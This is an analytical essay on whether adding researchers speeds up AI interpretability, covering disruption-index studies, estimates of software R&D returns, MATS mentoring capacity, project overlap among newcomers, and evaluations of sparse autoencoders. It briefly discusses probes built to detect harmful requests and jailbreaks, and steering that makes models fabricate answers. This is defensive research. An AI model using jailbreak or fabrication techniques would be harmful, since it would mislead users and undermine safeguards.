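Chu and Evans also reported that new papers in large fields were less "disruptive". When a field published 1,000 papers a year, 49% of them counted as disruptive. This fell to 27% at 10,000 papers a year and 13% at 100,000. The disruption scores came from a 2019 study of team size, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, in which Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They concluded that smaller teams tended to disrupt science with new ideas, while larger teams tended to develop existing ones.

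A paper scores highly on the index if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. The score's numerator is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, minus the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references. The denominator is the number of later papers that cite the paper, any of its references, or both. The score ranges from −1 to 1.

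The difference between small and large teams appeared even among teams of one to ten people, according to The Conversation's *Want disruptive research?*. This is the range that matters for interpretability, where many groups have five people or fewer. Evans told UChicago News, in *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, that funders should back "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts".

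That advice now looks much less well supported. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the result for scientific papers is largely an artefact of the index. Larger teams list more references, and a longer list lowers a paper's score regardless of its content.

Suppose six later papers cite a paper but none of its references, four cite it along with one of its references, and ten cite only the references. The score is (6 − 4) / 20 = 0.1. Now suppose the paper had listed several more references, two of the six also cite one of these, and another twenty papers cite only the added references. The score falls to (4 − 6) / 40 = −0.05, although the discovery is the same and the same ten papers cite it.

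Huang and Xie first reproduced the original pattern in about 47 million papers. They then randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were about as long as those of single-author papers, and recalculated the scores. The new scores rose with team size.

They also built a new index that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. The mean score on this index rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They then tested how often each index ranked a recognised breakthrough above an ordinary paper. For Nobel Prize-winning papers, the new index did so about 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the old index. For *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year, the old index did so only 26% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

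There is a strong case against the old index but a weaker one for the new index. A paper's score on the new index can rise just because more people cite it, and prize-winning papers are cited very often. Larger teams also tend to be cited more, so the index may partly measure fame. Huang and Xie re-examined only publications, so the findings on patents and software stand for now.

Their criticism may also affect the results on large fields. In Huang and Xie's data, the average score on the old index turns negative at about 11 references, and Chu and Evans counted a paper as disruptive if its score was above zero. If papers in larger fields have longer reference lists, some of the fall from 49% to 13% could come from how the index is calculated. The findings about the most-cited papers are more trustworthy because they don't use the index.

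These studies don't show what happens when a team hires one more person. Huang and Xie say they did not estimate the effect of adding an author, because large teams may differ from small ones in their topics, money and equipment. If a field gains a hundred researchers, the research on team size no longer gives a clear reason to split them into twenty teams rather than put them in one.

### Estimates for AI software

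AI software is probably the closest field to interpretability with usable numbers. Researchers there try to get the same performance from less computing power, so they can measure progress as gains in efficiency. If a new training method reaches last year's performance with half the computation, efficiency has doubled.

Most estimates in this area are of r, the "returns to research effort", which equals λ divided by (1 − φ) and so combines crowding (λ) with the effect of past discoveries (φ). When φ is below 1, a field that permanently doubles its researchers will eventually have about 2^r times as much knowledge as it would have had otherwise. With r = 1, knowledge eventually doubles, even if crowding limits the gains in the first few years.

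Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates r for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each update improves its playing strength, and Epoch AI converted these gains into equivalent amounts of extra computation. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The estimate was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a true value of 1 would not be surprising.

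At 0.83, permanently doubling the effort would eventually make the program about 1.8 times as efficient as it would otherwise be. This is a fairly good return, but effort here is measured by the number of tests, which a developer with more computers could double without recruiting anyone.

For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, Epoch AI used the number of authors publishing relevant work, which is closer to headcount. The central estimates of r were all above 1. However, Epoch AI had only a single average growth rate for output in each area, so it was in effect fitting its model to one data point, and it gives more weight to the chess result. For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues found an r of about 0.32, and Epoch AI's own attempt gave 0.25. Extra effort seems to produce far more progress in software research than in research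 in general.

Later work has not narrowed the range much. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models and got ranges on both sides of 1. One problem with such estimates is that counting papers about language misses ideas from other fields. Language models commonly use residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry information past a layer of the network, and these drew heavily on work in computer vision.

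Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, used a simpler method. If growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assumed that both roughly triple every year, which gives an r of 1. But in one of the estimates they list, efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1. They also point out that the number of employees at an AI company is a poor guide to its number of researchers.

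AI software could have a high r even if λ is low. If λ were 0.2, close to the average in the meta-analysis, r would be 2 with φ at 0.9 but only 0.67 with φ at 0.7. A funder who wants results within three years should care mostly about λ, and these studies provide little evidence about it.

### Would interpretability behave the same way?

None of these studies estimates λ for interpretability. Doing so would again require a measure of output that means the same thing from year to year, which the field lacks. One can still ask how interpretability differs from the fields economists have studied, and whether those differences make an extra researcher more or less useful.

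The chip industry had already been making chips for years by the early 1970s, but interpretability researchers have had only a few years to study today's kind of language model, so easy discoveries may remain. The test-awareness result on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests this, since a small team found it with a simple method.

Newcomers to interpretability also have less to learn than newcomers to an older science, and some of what earlier researchers learned may no longer matter. If Shone and Dunlap are right about single neurons, a student starting now can skip part of what researchers learned about sparse autoencoders, much as later astronomers could skip epicycles, though on a smaller scale.

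Shared tools could also raise later output, which would make φ larger in the equation. A library that lets anyone record and overwrite a model's activations saves time even for researchers who join years later.

Chu and Evans found the most stagnation in fields that publish tens of thousands of papers a year, and interpretability publishes far fewer. *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* suggests that small, new fields may explore various lines of inquiry before settling on a fruitful one. But interpretability researchers submit much of their work to the same conferences as the rest of machine learning, where reviewers and readers already have far too many papers, so the field may suffer from crowding caused mostly by other machine learning research.

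Interpretability differs most from other sciences in that its object of study keeps changing. A detailed map of one language model may be of little practical use once its developer replaces the model, whereas a fact about silicon established in 1975 is still true. Economists can allow for this by subtracting a depreciation term from the equation, as they do for machines that wear out.

In a hypothetical field, 100 researchers produce 50 useful findings a year, and a quarter of existing findings go out of date each year. If φ is zero, so that old findings neither help nor hinder new ones, the stock of current findings levels off at 200, where the field gains 50 a year and loses 50. If the headcount doubles and λ is 0.75, the field produces 84 findings a year and the stock levels off at 336.

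Now suppose that developers replace their models faster, and half of all findings go out of date each year. The larger field ends up with 168 current findings, fewer than it had with half as many researchers. Each added researcher still helps, since the number would have fallen to 100 without them, but a comparison of the field before and after would not show this.

Nobody knows the real rate of depreciation, and it surely differs between kinds of work. A probe trained on one model will generally not work on another, but the technique for training probes carries over. Methods probably last longer than descriptions of particular models, though they can also go out of date, as shown by Nanda and colleagues' complaint that existing techniques work poorly on long chains of reasoning. If methods do last longer, an extra researcher who improves a general method may be worth more in the long run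 than one who maps another circuit in this year's model.

Researchers can estimate λ without solving the problem of measuring progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams at AI companies randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make if they doubled only their researchers, only their computing power, or both.

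The same questions would work for interpretability. A team leader who answers "about 1.4 times" to the question about researchers implies a λ of 0.5 for that team. The λ for the whole field could well be lower, because the leader can see when two team members are running the same experiment, but not when another team is also running it.

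## Can experienced researchers supervise all the newcomers?

A newcomer with a laptop and a tutorial can run an interpretability experiment on GPT-2 within days. Tutorials help less with deciding which experiment to run, when to abandon it and whether to believe the result. People mostly learn to make these decisions from an experienced researcher who reviews their work. A shortage of such researchers could be one reason adding people brings less than proportional progress.

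### What a supervisor adds

Beginners can think of many questions about a model's internals but often can't tell which answers would be useful. Helping them choose may be the most valuable thing a supervisor does, because even a well-run project is pointless if nobody would use the answer. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports a survey of people who had just finished MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with senior mentors for about ten weeks. One fellow praised a mentor's advice on research directions and said they would have done "waaaaay less valuable research" alone.

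Supervisors can also warn newcomers about dead ends. Researchers rarely write up failed projects, so someone who reads every published paper still sees mostly the ideas that worked. A supervisor who has watched two groups try an idea and give up can mention it at the first meeting and save the newcomer three months.

Some results look right but aren't. For example, a beginner might train a probe to detect lies and find that it is correct 95% of the time. Their supervisor asks whether the lies in the dataset are longer than the true statements. They are, and a classifier that uses only sentence length is correct 93% of the time, so the probe may have learned very little about lying. The beginner may well have read about this kind of mistake and still not noticed it in their own data.

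MATS uses "taste" for this sort of judgement, including knowing which assumptions to test and when to stop or change direction. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, fellows rated their taste 1.35 points higher on a ten-point scale than before, and their breadth of knowledge 1.93 points higher. Self-ratings are a weak measure, but taste plausibly takes longer to acquire than facts.

### How supervision gets diluted

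Suppose a field has 20 senior researchers who each spend six hours a week on supervision. Sixty newcomers would get two hours each, and doubling the intake to 120 would cut that to one hour. If 60% of projects produce a useful result with two hours of supervision a week, and 45% do with one hour, then 60 newcomers would produce 36 useful results and 120 would produce 54.

The sixty extra people therefore added 18 results, or 0.3 each, half the original average. The crowding exponent λ would be about 0.58 here even if no two newcomers chose the same project.

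The outcome is much worse if supervision is useless below some minimum amount of time. A supervisor might need half an hour to catch up on what a newcomer did last week. With 240 newcomers, each gets only half an hour, which leaves no time for advice. If only 10% of projects then succeed, the 240 newcomers produce 24 results, fewer than the original 60 did.

These examples hold the hours of supervision fixed, but a senior researcher can supervise more people by doing less research. That protects the newcomers' projects but slows the senior researcher's own work, which is less visible. MATS mentors seem to make room for extra fellows mainly in this way. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 mentors what they would give up to take on one more fellow, 95% said progress on their own projects, and only 20% said time with their other fellows.

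### What hiring managers report

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*. Most of the interviews were about technical AI safety, and fewer were about policy and governance. Teichman concluded that a lack of senior people who can supervise others is a major bottleneck for technical organisations. Even with enough money, each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality falls.

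According to Teichman, organisations respond by becoming extremely selective. They can't spare the time to train people, so they look for applicants who can already set a research direction and work alone. They also rely heavily on references from colleagues they trust, because a bad hire uses up supervision they can't replace. Some complained that a three-month fellowship is too short to show whether someone is independent or does well only under close supervision.

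This is useful testimony from people who make hiring decisions, but Teichman describes it as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It doesn't include an estimate of how many juniors are too many, and it covers AI safety as a whole, so the limit for interpretability could be different. MATS also has some stake in the diagnosis, because it exists to train junior researchers and connect them with mentors. Supervision wasn't the limit everywhere, since some larger organisations had room for more people but couldn't get internal approval to hire them.

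How many people a researcher can supervise must depend on what supervision involves. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had as many as 18 direct reports. Giving each of them two hours a week would take 36 hours. A manager with that many reports needs people who can work mostly on their own, and Kidd said that fast-growing teams ask whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management.

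*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring, also finds that junior researchers are plentiful and senior ones scarce. It relies on Teichman's interviews for this finding, so it is only partly independent evidence. It also projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from AI safety research fellowships in 2026. By comparison, McAleese estimated that all of technical AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents in 2025.

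If 2,250 fellows each got two hours of supervision a week for ten weeks, that would take 45,000 hours. Spread over 600 researchers, it is 75 hours each, or about two working weeks a year, which sounds manageable. If only a quarter of the 600 are experienced enough to supervise, each of them would need to spend 300 hours, or seven and a half weeks. Fellows who go on to jobs in the field will need more supervision after that.

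### Fellows and mentors at MATS

MATS has published enough cohort data to check whether mentors have become scarcer relative to fellows. The summer 2023 numbers come from Rocket, Gil and colleagues. The summer 2025 totals are the same on MATS's *Summer 2025* page and in *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025). The winter 2026 figures come from MATS's account of its closing symposium, and the summer 2026 figures are the ones MATS announced before the programme began.

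| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | over 50 | 1.7 or less |
| Summer 2026 (announced) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The winter 2023–24 ratio is a little uncertain because the retrospective gives 20 mentors in its summary and 23 in the main text. With 23, the ratio would be 2.7. Either way, the number of fellows per mentor has fallen a lot, whereas simple dilution would have raised it.

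In winter 2023–24, money limited the number of MATS fellows more than the supply of mentors did. MATS could not afford as many fellows as its mentors wanted, and most mentors got fewer than they had asked for. Fellows rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38% called it the most valuable part of the programme.

Dilution could still have happened if the newer mentors gave much less time. In winter 2023–24, fellows reported that their mentors spent a mean of 3.0 hours a week communicating with them, and a median of 2.0. At 3.2 fellows per mentor, the mean implies up to about nine and a half hours a week for the average mentor, or less if several fellows counted the same group meetings. Giving each fellow the same three hours would have taken a mentor only about five hours a week in summer 2025 and 3.6 in summer 2026.

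MATS hasn't published comparable measurements of mentors' hours for the later cohorts. On its summer 2026 page, it promises at least one hour a week. One group of mentors offers an hour but says two or three are not uncommon, and another mentor meets mentees as a group for an hour a week and arranges extra meetings as needed. Some streams on the autumn 2026 page offer 30 to 60 minutes. But mentors in winter 2023–24 also promised only weekly meetings, and many gave more, so the advertised minimum doesn't show that mentors now give less time.

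The later totals may also include people who do less mentoring. In a large stream run by Anthropic and other organisations in summer 2026, each project had a primary mentor, and some also had co-mentors who came to meetings as needed. A co-mentor who attends meetings twice a month counts the same in these totals as someone who supervises four fellows alone.

Mentors also share the work unevenly. Ten of the 63 fellows in winter 2023–24 came through the selection process of one mentor, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, while the average mentor had about three fellows.

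There is less evidence on whether mentors have become less experienced. MATS already relied heavily on first-time mentors in winter 2023–24, when 16 of the 23 mentors listed were new to the programme. In summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors and the cohort had 57. Kidd says MATS surveys 20 to 40 senior researchers and leaders when choosing mentors. MATS evidently turns some applicants away, but we can infer little from that about how well the mentors it chooses can supervise.

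If supervision had become much worse, mentors might be less happy with their fellows' work. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives mentors' average ratings of fellows in four successive cohorts, ending in winter 2026. The averages were 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10, with no sign of a decline. Each rating combined research execution, skill in the subject, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims.

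But the fellows may have changed too. MATS accepted 15% of applicants in winter 2023–24, but made offers to only about 5% for summer 2026 (about 120 of some 2,200). More capable fellows could get the same ratings with less help. MATS (2026) also found that mentors' scores on the separate qualities mostly moved together, so the scores may reflect a general impression of the fellow more than the quality of the research.

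I would expect publications to be a better test eventually, but later cohorts have had less time to publish.

 Fellows from winter 2026 had had only about six months when MATS compared the cohorts.

Only some of these fellows work on interpretability. In winter 2023–24, 52% of the final presentations featured it, and MATS planned to make it less dominant. By winter 2026, 17 of the 54 posters (31%) were on interpretability. The two counts may not define interpretability in exactly the same way, but MATS has grown faster than its intake of interpretability fellows.

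### How quickly can newcomers become mentors?

Some of today's newcomers will be supervising others in a few years. A small model shows how much this could help. M(t) is the number of mentors in year t. Each mentor trains m newcomers a year, and a share s of those newcomers become mentors after a delay of d years:

M(t+1) = M(t) + s · m · M(t − d)

If 20 mentors each train three newcomers a year, and a tenth of those newcomers eventually become mentors, one year's 60 trainees will produce six new mentors. With no delay, the number of mentors would grow by 30% in the first year, from 20 to 26. A delay slows growth because each year's new mentors come from an earlier, smaller group of trainees. The table shows the model's long-run yearly growth when each mentor trains three newcomers a year.

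| Share who become mentors (s) | Delay of 1 year | Delay of 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 11% |
| 10% | 24% | 18% |
| 20% | 42% | 28% |

With s at 10% and a three-year delay, the number of mentors doubles about every four years, and the field can increase its intake at the same pace without giving anyone less attention. That is slightly slower than McAleese's 21% growth rate for technical AI safety and far slower than the growth in applications to MATS, which Kidd puts at 40% to 70% a year.

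Nobody has published a value of s for interpretability. MATS says that 10% of its alumni have co-founded an active AI safety start-up, and in winter 2023–24 mentors judged 16% of the fellows they assessed capable of founding a research organisation. Founding an organisation isn't the same as supervising someone, but these figures make a tenth seem a reasonable value to try. Some alumni do return as mentors, including Jesse Hoogland of the research group Timaeus, who mentored in winter 2023–24.

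Taking more newcomers per mentor can leave the field with less supervision in the long run, because each newcomer gets less attention and is less likely to become a mentor. Suppose the 20 mentors take six newcomers each instead of three, and the share who become mentors falls from 10% to 5%. The field then trains 120 people a year instead of 60 but still gains only six mentors. If the share falls to 4%, it gains fewer than five.

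The model doesn't include mentors leaving. If two of the 20 stop each year, two of the six new mentors only replace them. Kidd mentioned that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had mentored for years, didn't have time for the next programme.

It also leaves out experienced people who arrive from elsewhere, and they have mattered more for MATS so far. The number of MATS mentors nearly tripled between winter 2023–24 and summer 2025, much faster than in any row of the table, because the programme could recruit people who were already experienced. Applications from would-be mentors have been growing by about 50% a year, according to Kidd. A field can grow quickly this way as long as there are still experienced researchers who aren't mentoring or who can move over from neighbouring subjects.

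### Making senior time go further

Senior researchers can delegate part of supervision. In autumn 2023, MATS tried out a new role, the research manager, to help Anthropic researcher Ethan Perez supervise his fellows. The manager met each fellow every week to ask about their progress, main obstacles, computing needs and any feedback for Perez, then summarized the answers in a report. Perez said the reports provided almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins.

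MATS extended research management to most of the next cohort. The median fellow estimated that it helped them accomplish 10% more, and the median mentor said the same about their own work. The typical fellow also reported gaining ten productive hours over the ten weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 2.5% more time, so either the hours were much better spent or the estimates are rough. Rocket and colleagues had no comparison group of fellows without a research manager.

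More than half of the mentors surveyed said they would probably not have spent the extra time themselves, so research managers seem to have added support that fellows would otherwise have lacked. But the shortage of experienced people affects research managers too, to some extent. Of the mentors who had a research manager, 40% suggested that the manager could have more research experience. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says research managers are particularly hard to find, but also argues that a good one needn't be a great researcher.

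In the large summer 2026 stream, the primary mentor made the main decisions, and co-mentors gave feedback when a project needed it. Some teams also met daily without any mentor. Co-mentoring could let a less experienced researcher learn to supervise without taking full responsibility for a project. MATS mentors in winter 2023–24 estimated that their mentoring ability had improved by 18% on average, so practice may help, but MATS hasn't published a comparison of co-mentored projects with others.

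Fellows also help each other. Among those who did not choose mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme, half chose their peers. One fellow whose mentor was not very involved got enough guidance from another fellow and a research manager. Peer guidance works best when at least one peer has seen the problem before.

Teaching and written advice can reach many more people than individual meetings. Before the winter 2023–24 programme, Nanda accepted 30 people into a month of remote training, with lectures, reading groups and sessions in which they watched Nanda do research live. They then spent two weeks doing research in pairs, and ten continued to the main programme. Nanda has also written a free guide to becoming a mechanistic interpretability researcher. In it, Nanda advises people to learn the basics quickly, then start small projects.

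A guide takes its author no extra time when another thousand people read it. Readers can learn from it to check whether a simpler explanation fits their result, but a supervisor can look at their data and suggest one. Participants probably learn more of this in the sprint, because they have to produce and defend a result. The sprint is also used to select people, so the later success of the ten who continued wouldn't show how much the training helped them.

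Organisations could also save supervision by selecting people who need little of it, but MATS's data suggest that such people are hard to identify. Scores on a general coding test predicted who got into the programme but not how highly mentors rated them afterwards. Across three cohorts, all the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, partly because MATS had already rejected the weaker applicants, which makes the remaining differences harder to predict.

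AI systems can answer a beginner's questions at any hour, explain an unfamiliar paper and find a bug. They could give much of the routine help that now takes up a supervisor's time. But Teichman's interviewees said that senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than juniors did. Senior engineers noticed and fixed poorly designed code that the tools generated, while juniors often accepted it and built on it until someone had to rewrite the whole thing.

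A beginner in interpretability could make the same mistake with an experiment. If an AI assistant produces a convincing plot in ten minutes, the beginner can bring five questionable results to the weekly meeting instead of one, and the supervisor has more to check. The interviews were about software engineering and date from late 2025. AI systems have improved a great deal since then and may now catch more of a beginner's errors, but we can't tell from the interviews whether they do.

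### Which newcomers need supervision and which provide it

Newcomers differ in what they need from senior researchers. For an earlier study in 2024, MATS interviewed people at 31 AI safety organisations and teams and described three types of researcher. Connectors turn theoretical ideas about AI safety into new lines of experimental research. Iterators develop existing lines by running experiments and deciding what to try next. Amplifiers make other people more productive, for instance by managing projects or research staff.

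Most people in AI safety are Iterators, and organisations mainly want to hire more of them. Connectors are rare on the job market because people who can start a new research direction often lead their own organisation. Kidd says Amplifiers are most in demand at organisations with about 10 to 30 staff, which need managers who also understand research.

People at MATS don't quite agree on who will be scarcest next. In Teichman's interviews, most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the everyday experimental work. Kidd expects Amplifiers to be the most sought-after, but says this depends on a personal forecast of AI progress.

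Ten new Iterators would need 20 hours of supervision a week, at two hours each. An Amplifier who provides half of that saves a senior researcher ten hours a week, even if the Amplifier never runs an experiment.

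## Do newcomers repeat each other's easy projects?

A well-supervised newcomer can still add nothing if somebody else is about to publish the same result. Newcomers have good reasons to choose similar projects. Experienced researchers choose similar projects too. In 2023 and 2024, much of the field worked on one method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which later did badly in comparisons with much simpler methods.

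### Why newcomers choose alike

Tutorials tend to use small open-weight models because anyone can run them. A beginner who finishes a tutorial knows a particular model, a software library and a few worked examples, so the easiest next project is a variation on those.

For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues needed published circuit analyses that described what each component does. Four of the six they used were on versions of GPT-2. Two studied the same task in different small models, which was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They weren't trying to sample the whole field, but their choices suggest where the detailed work is concentrated.

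Free tools have a similar effect. Google DeepMind trained a large set of SAEs for its open-weight Gemma 2 models and released them as Gemma Scope. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) chose Gemma 2 for *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering and concept detection, partly because using ready-made SAEs saved them the cost of training their own. Others made the same choice, and it was sensible for each of them.

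Newcomers also read the same lists of open problems. The review by Sharkey and colleagues has 29 authors from nearly twenty organisations, so it's a good guide to what the field wants done. Most of its problems are broad, such as finding a better theoretical basis for dividing a network into parts, and two people can work on the same one without repeating each other. They are more likely to repeat each other if they work from a list of specific experiments.

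Newcomers also choose similar projects because some methods are fashionable. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a strong bias among interpretability researchers, including its own authors, towards fancy and intellectually satisfying techniques. A newcomer on a ten-week fellowship has a further reason to work on a popular method, since the code already exists and reviewers know why the topic matters.

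### How fast the easy projects run out

Imagine a list of K easy projects and N people who each pick one at random, without knowing what the others picked. One person misses a given project with probability 1 − 1/K, so all N people miss it with probability (1 − 1/K)^N. The expected number of different projects is therefore:

K(1 − (1 − 1/K)^N)

With 50 projects on the list, the formula gives these results.

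| People | Different projects they cover | Chance that the next person picks a new one |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 60% |
| 50 | 32 | 36% |
| 100 | 43 | 13% |
| 200 | 49 | 2% |

Going from 50 people to 100 increases the number of distinct projects by only 36%, which corresponds to a crowding exponent λ of about 0.45. Going from 100 to 200 increases it by 13%. Everyone in this example is equally able and equally well supervised, so the diminishing returns come entirely from people picking the same projects.

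People favor fashionable projects, which makes the overlap worse than if they picked at random. If four-fifths of the people choose among the ten most popular projects, 50 people cover only 19 projects instead of 32. A public sign-up sheet would prevent most of this overlap. With one, 50 people could cover all 50 projects, whereas it would take about 194 people picking at random to cover 49.

The list of easy projects can also grow. If 100 people each pick at random from 100 projects, they will cover an expected 63 different ones, twice what 50 people would cover from a list of 50. A field can therefore double its headcount without a larger share of projects overlapping, as long as someone keeps finding enough new ones for beginners. In 2023, a new method supplied dozens at once.

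### From two papers to a crowd

Two groups published work applying sparse autoencoders to language models within weeks of each other in autumn 2023, one led by Hoagy Cunningham and the other by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. Neel Nanda posted an open-source replication of Anthropic's work that October.

Sparse autoencoders were attractive because researchers didn't have to decide in advance which features to look for. There was also plenty to improve. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) lists ten variants from 2024 alone. For example, the TopK variant lets only a fixed number of features be active at a time, and the Matryoshka variant learns broad and narrow features together.

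Most people who designed these variants had the same goal, to rebuild the model's activity more accurately without using more features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large SAE could in theory rebuild that activity perfectly with one active feature at a time and still give no useful insight into the model.

Training an SAE to use few active features can also distort the features. All pigs are mammals, so an SAE with both a "pig" and a "mammal" feature needs two active features for a text about pigs. It needs only one if it instead learns "pig" and "mammal, except pigs". Researchers call this feature absorption. A feature that seems to mean "starts with S" may activate on 95% of words that start with S and fail to activate on the rest for no apparent reason.

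SAEBench tried to measure more of what users care about. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven types, mostly on two small models, and scored them on eight metrics, including absorption and how well a single feature matches a known concept. The types that did best on the usual trade-off often did not do best on other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at rebuilding the model's activity but came first on five of the eight metrics at typical settings. Researchers who had spent 2024 improving the trade-off could no longer assume that their work had made SAEs more useful.

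### The tests of 2025

SAEBench mainly compared SAEs with each other. In early 2025 several groups asked whether SAEs beat methods that were already available.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful requests. They expected an advantage because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data, and so should work better on new kinds of requests. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into dropping its safeguards), and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

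The baseline, an ordinary linear probe on the model's raw activity, scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

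Part of the problem was that the SAEs had thrown away relevant information. A linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction of the activity did worse on the new prompts than one trained on the original activity. But Smith and colleagues also came to doubt their prediction. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might do worse than a linear probe.

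In AxBench, a broader test, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features and measured how well various methods could detect each concept in a text and steer the model towards it. For steering, a language model scored each answer on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The combined score runs from 0 to 2 and drops sharply if the answer fails on any of the three.

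| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Subtracting one average from another beat the SAEs at both jobs, and it takes only a few lines of code and some labelled examples. Asking the model to include the concept worked far better than any SAE. Christopher Potts, a co-author, warmly defended interpretability's record later that year, so the test was hardly hostile to the field.

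The last two rows suggest that bad labels were part of the problem. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so in many cases a suitable feature existed but the published labels pointed to the wrong one. However, steering did not improve.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) looked for conditions that ought to suit SAEs, such as very little data or many wrong labels. They report that SAE probes sometimes won on a single dataset, but that adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. In their later reflections, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe repeatedly getting a promising result, working hard on a strong baseline, and seeing the advantage disappear. They found this discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win".

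Smith and colleagues decided to make SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had put too much into it. This became part of the DeepMind team's wider change of direction.

### Where the method still helps

SAEs have done better when researchers don't know what to look for. Smith and colleagues saw this while preparing their own test, when one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could score well by detecting punctuation. They cleaned the data, which helped the linear probe too, and they doubt they would have noticed the flaw with linear probes alone. However, Kantamneni and Engels succeeded at similar investigations with simpler tools.

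Two newcomers, MATS fellows Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, found something new even with the field's most fashionable method, SAEs. While studying why models make things up, they came across features that seemed to be active only when the model knew facts about the person or place in question. By steering with these features, they could make a model invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, or claim ignorance on an easy question.

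*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends using SAEs to find surprises, but building a dataset when a researcher already has a specific question.

### What researchers found in 2026

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 made-up features, so they knew which features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should find. In the more realistic version of the test, some features were much more common than others. All four types of SAE reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining about 71% of their variation. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

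They then trained SAEs on real models with some parts fixed at random values or allowed to change only slightly from them. These restricted SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on how interpretable their features were (0.87 against 0.90) and on matching known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). On a test of editing a model's stored information about a place, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. A good score on these tests is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found something real, though the results don't prove that ordinary SAEs find nothing real.

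*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, which Chanin had helped write, and found two of its metrics unusable. Both were meant to measure how cleanly deleting a few features removes a single concept, but at some settings an SAE's score on them fell as it trained. Karvonen and colleagues had cited results on one of these metrics as some of the clearest evidence for Matryoshka SAEs.

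Most of the other metrics did not reliably distinguish between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four slight variants three times each, with different random starting points. Only seven of 34 measurements separated the variants with any confidence, and four of those seven were basic measures of how well the SAE reconstructs the model's activations. On several others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

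This matters a lot when many people are proposing small improvements. If a new variant is no better than the old one, and the two are compared on eight unrelated metrics that are mostly noise, the new one will win on at least one metric 255 times out of 256. (Chanin found that the metrics' rankings of similar SAEs were nearly unrelated.) The author can honestly report an improvement, and the next newcomer builds on it.

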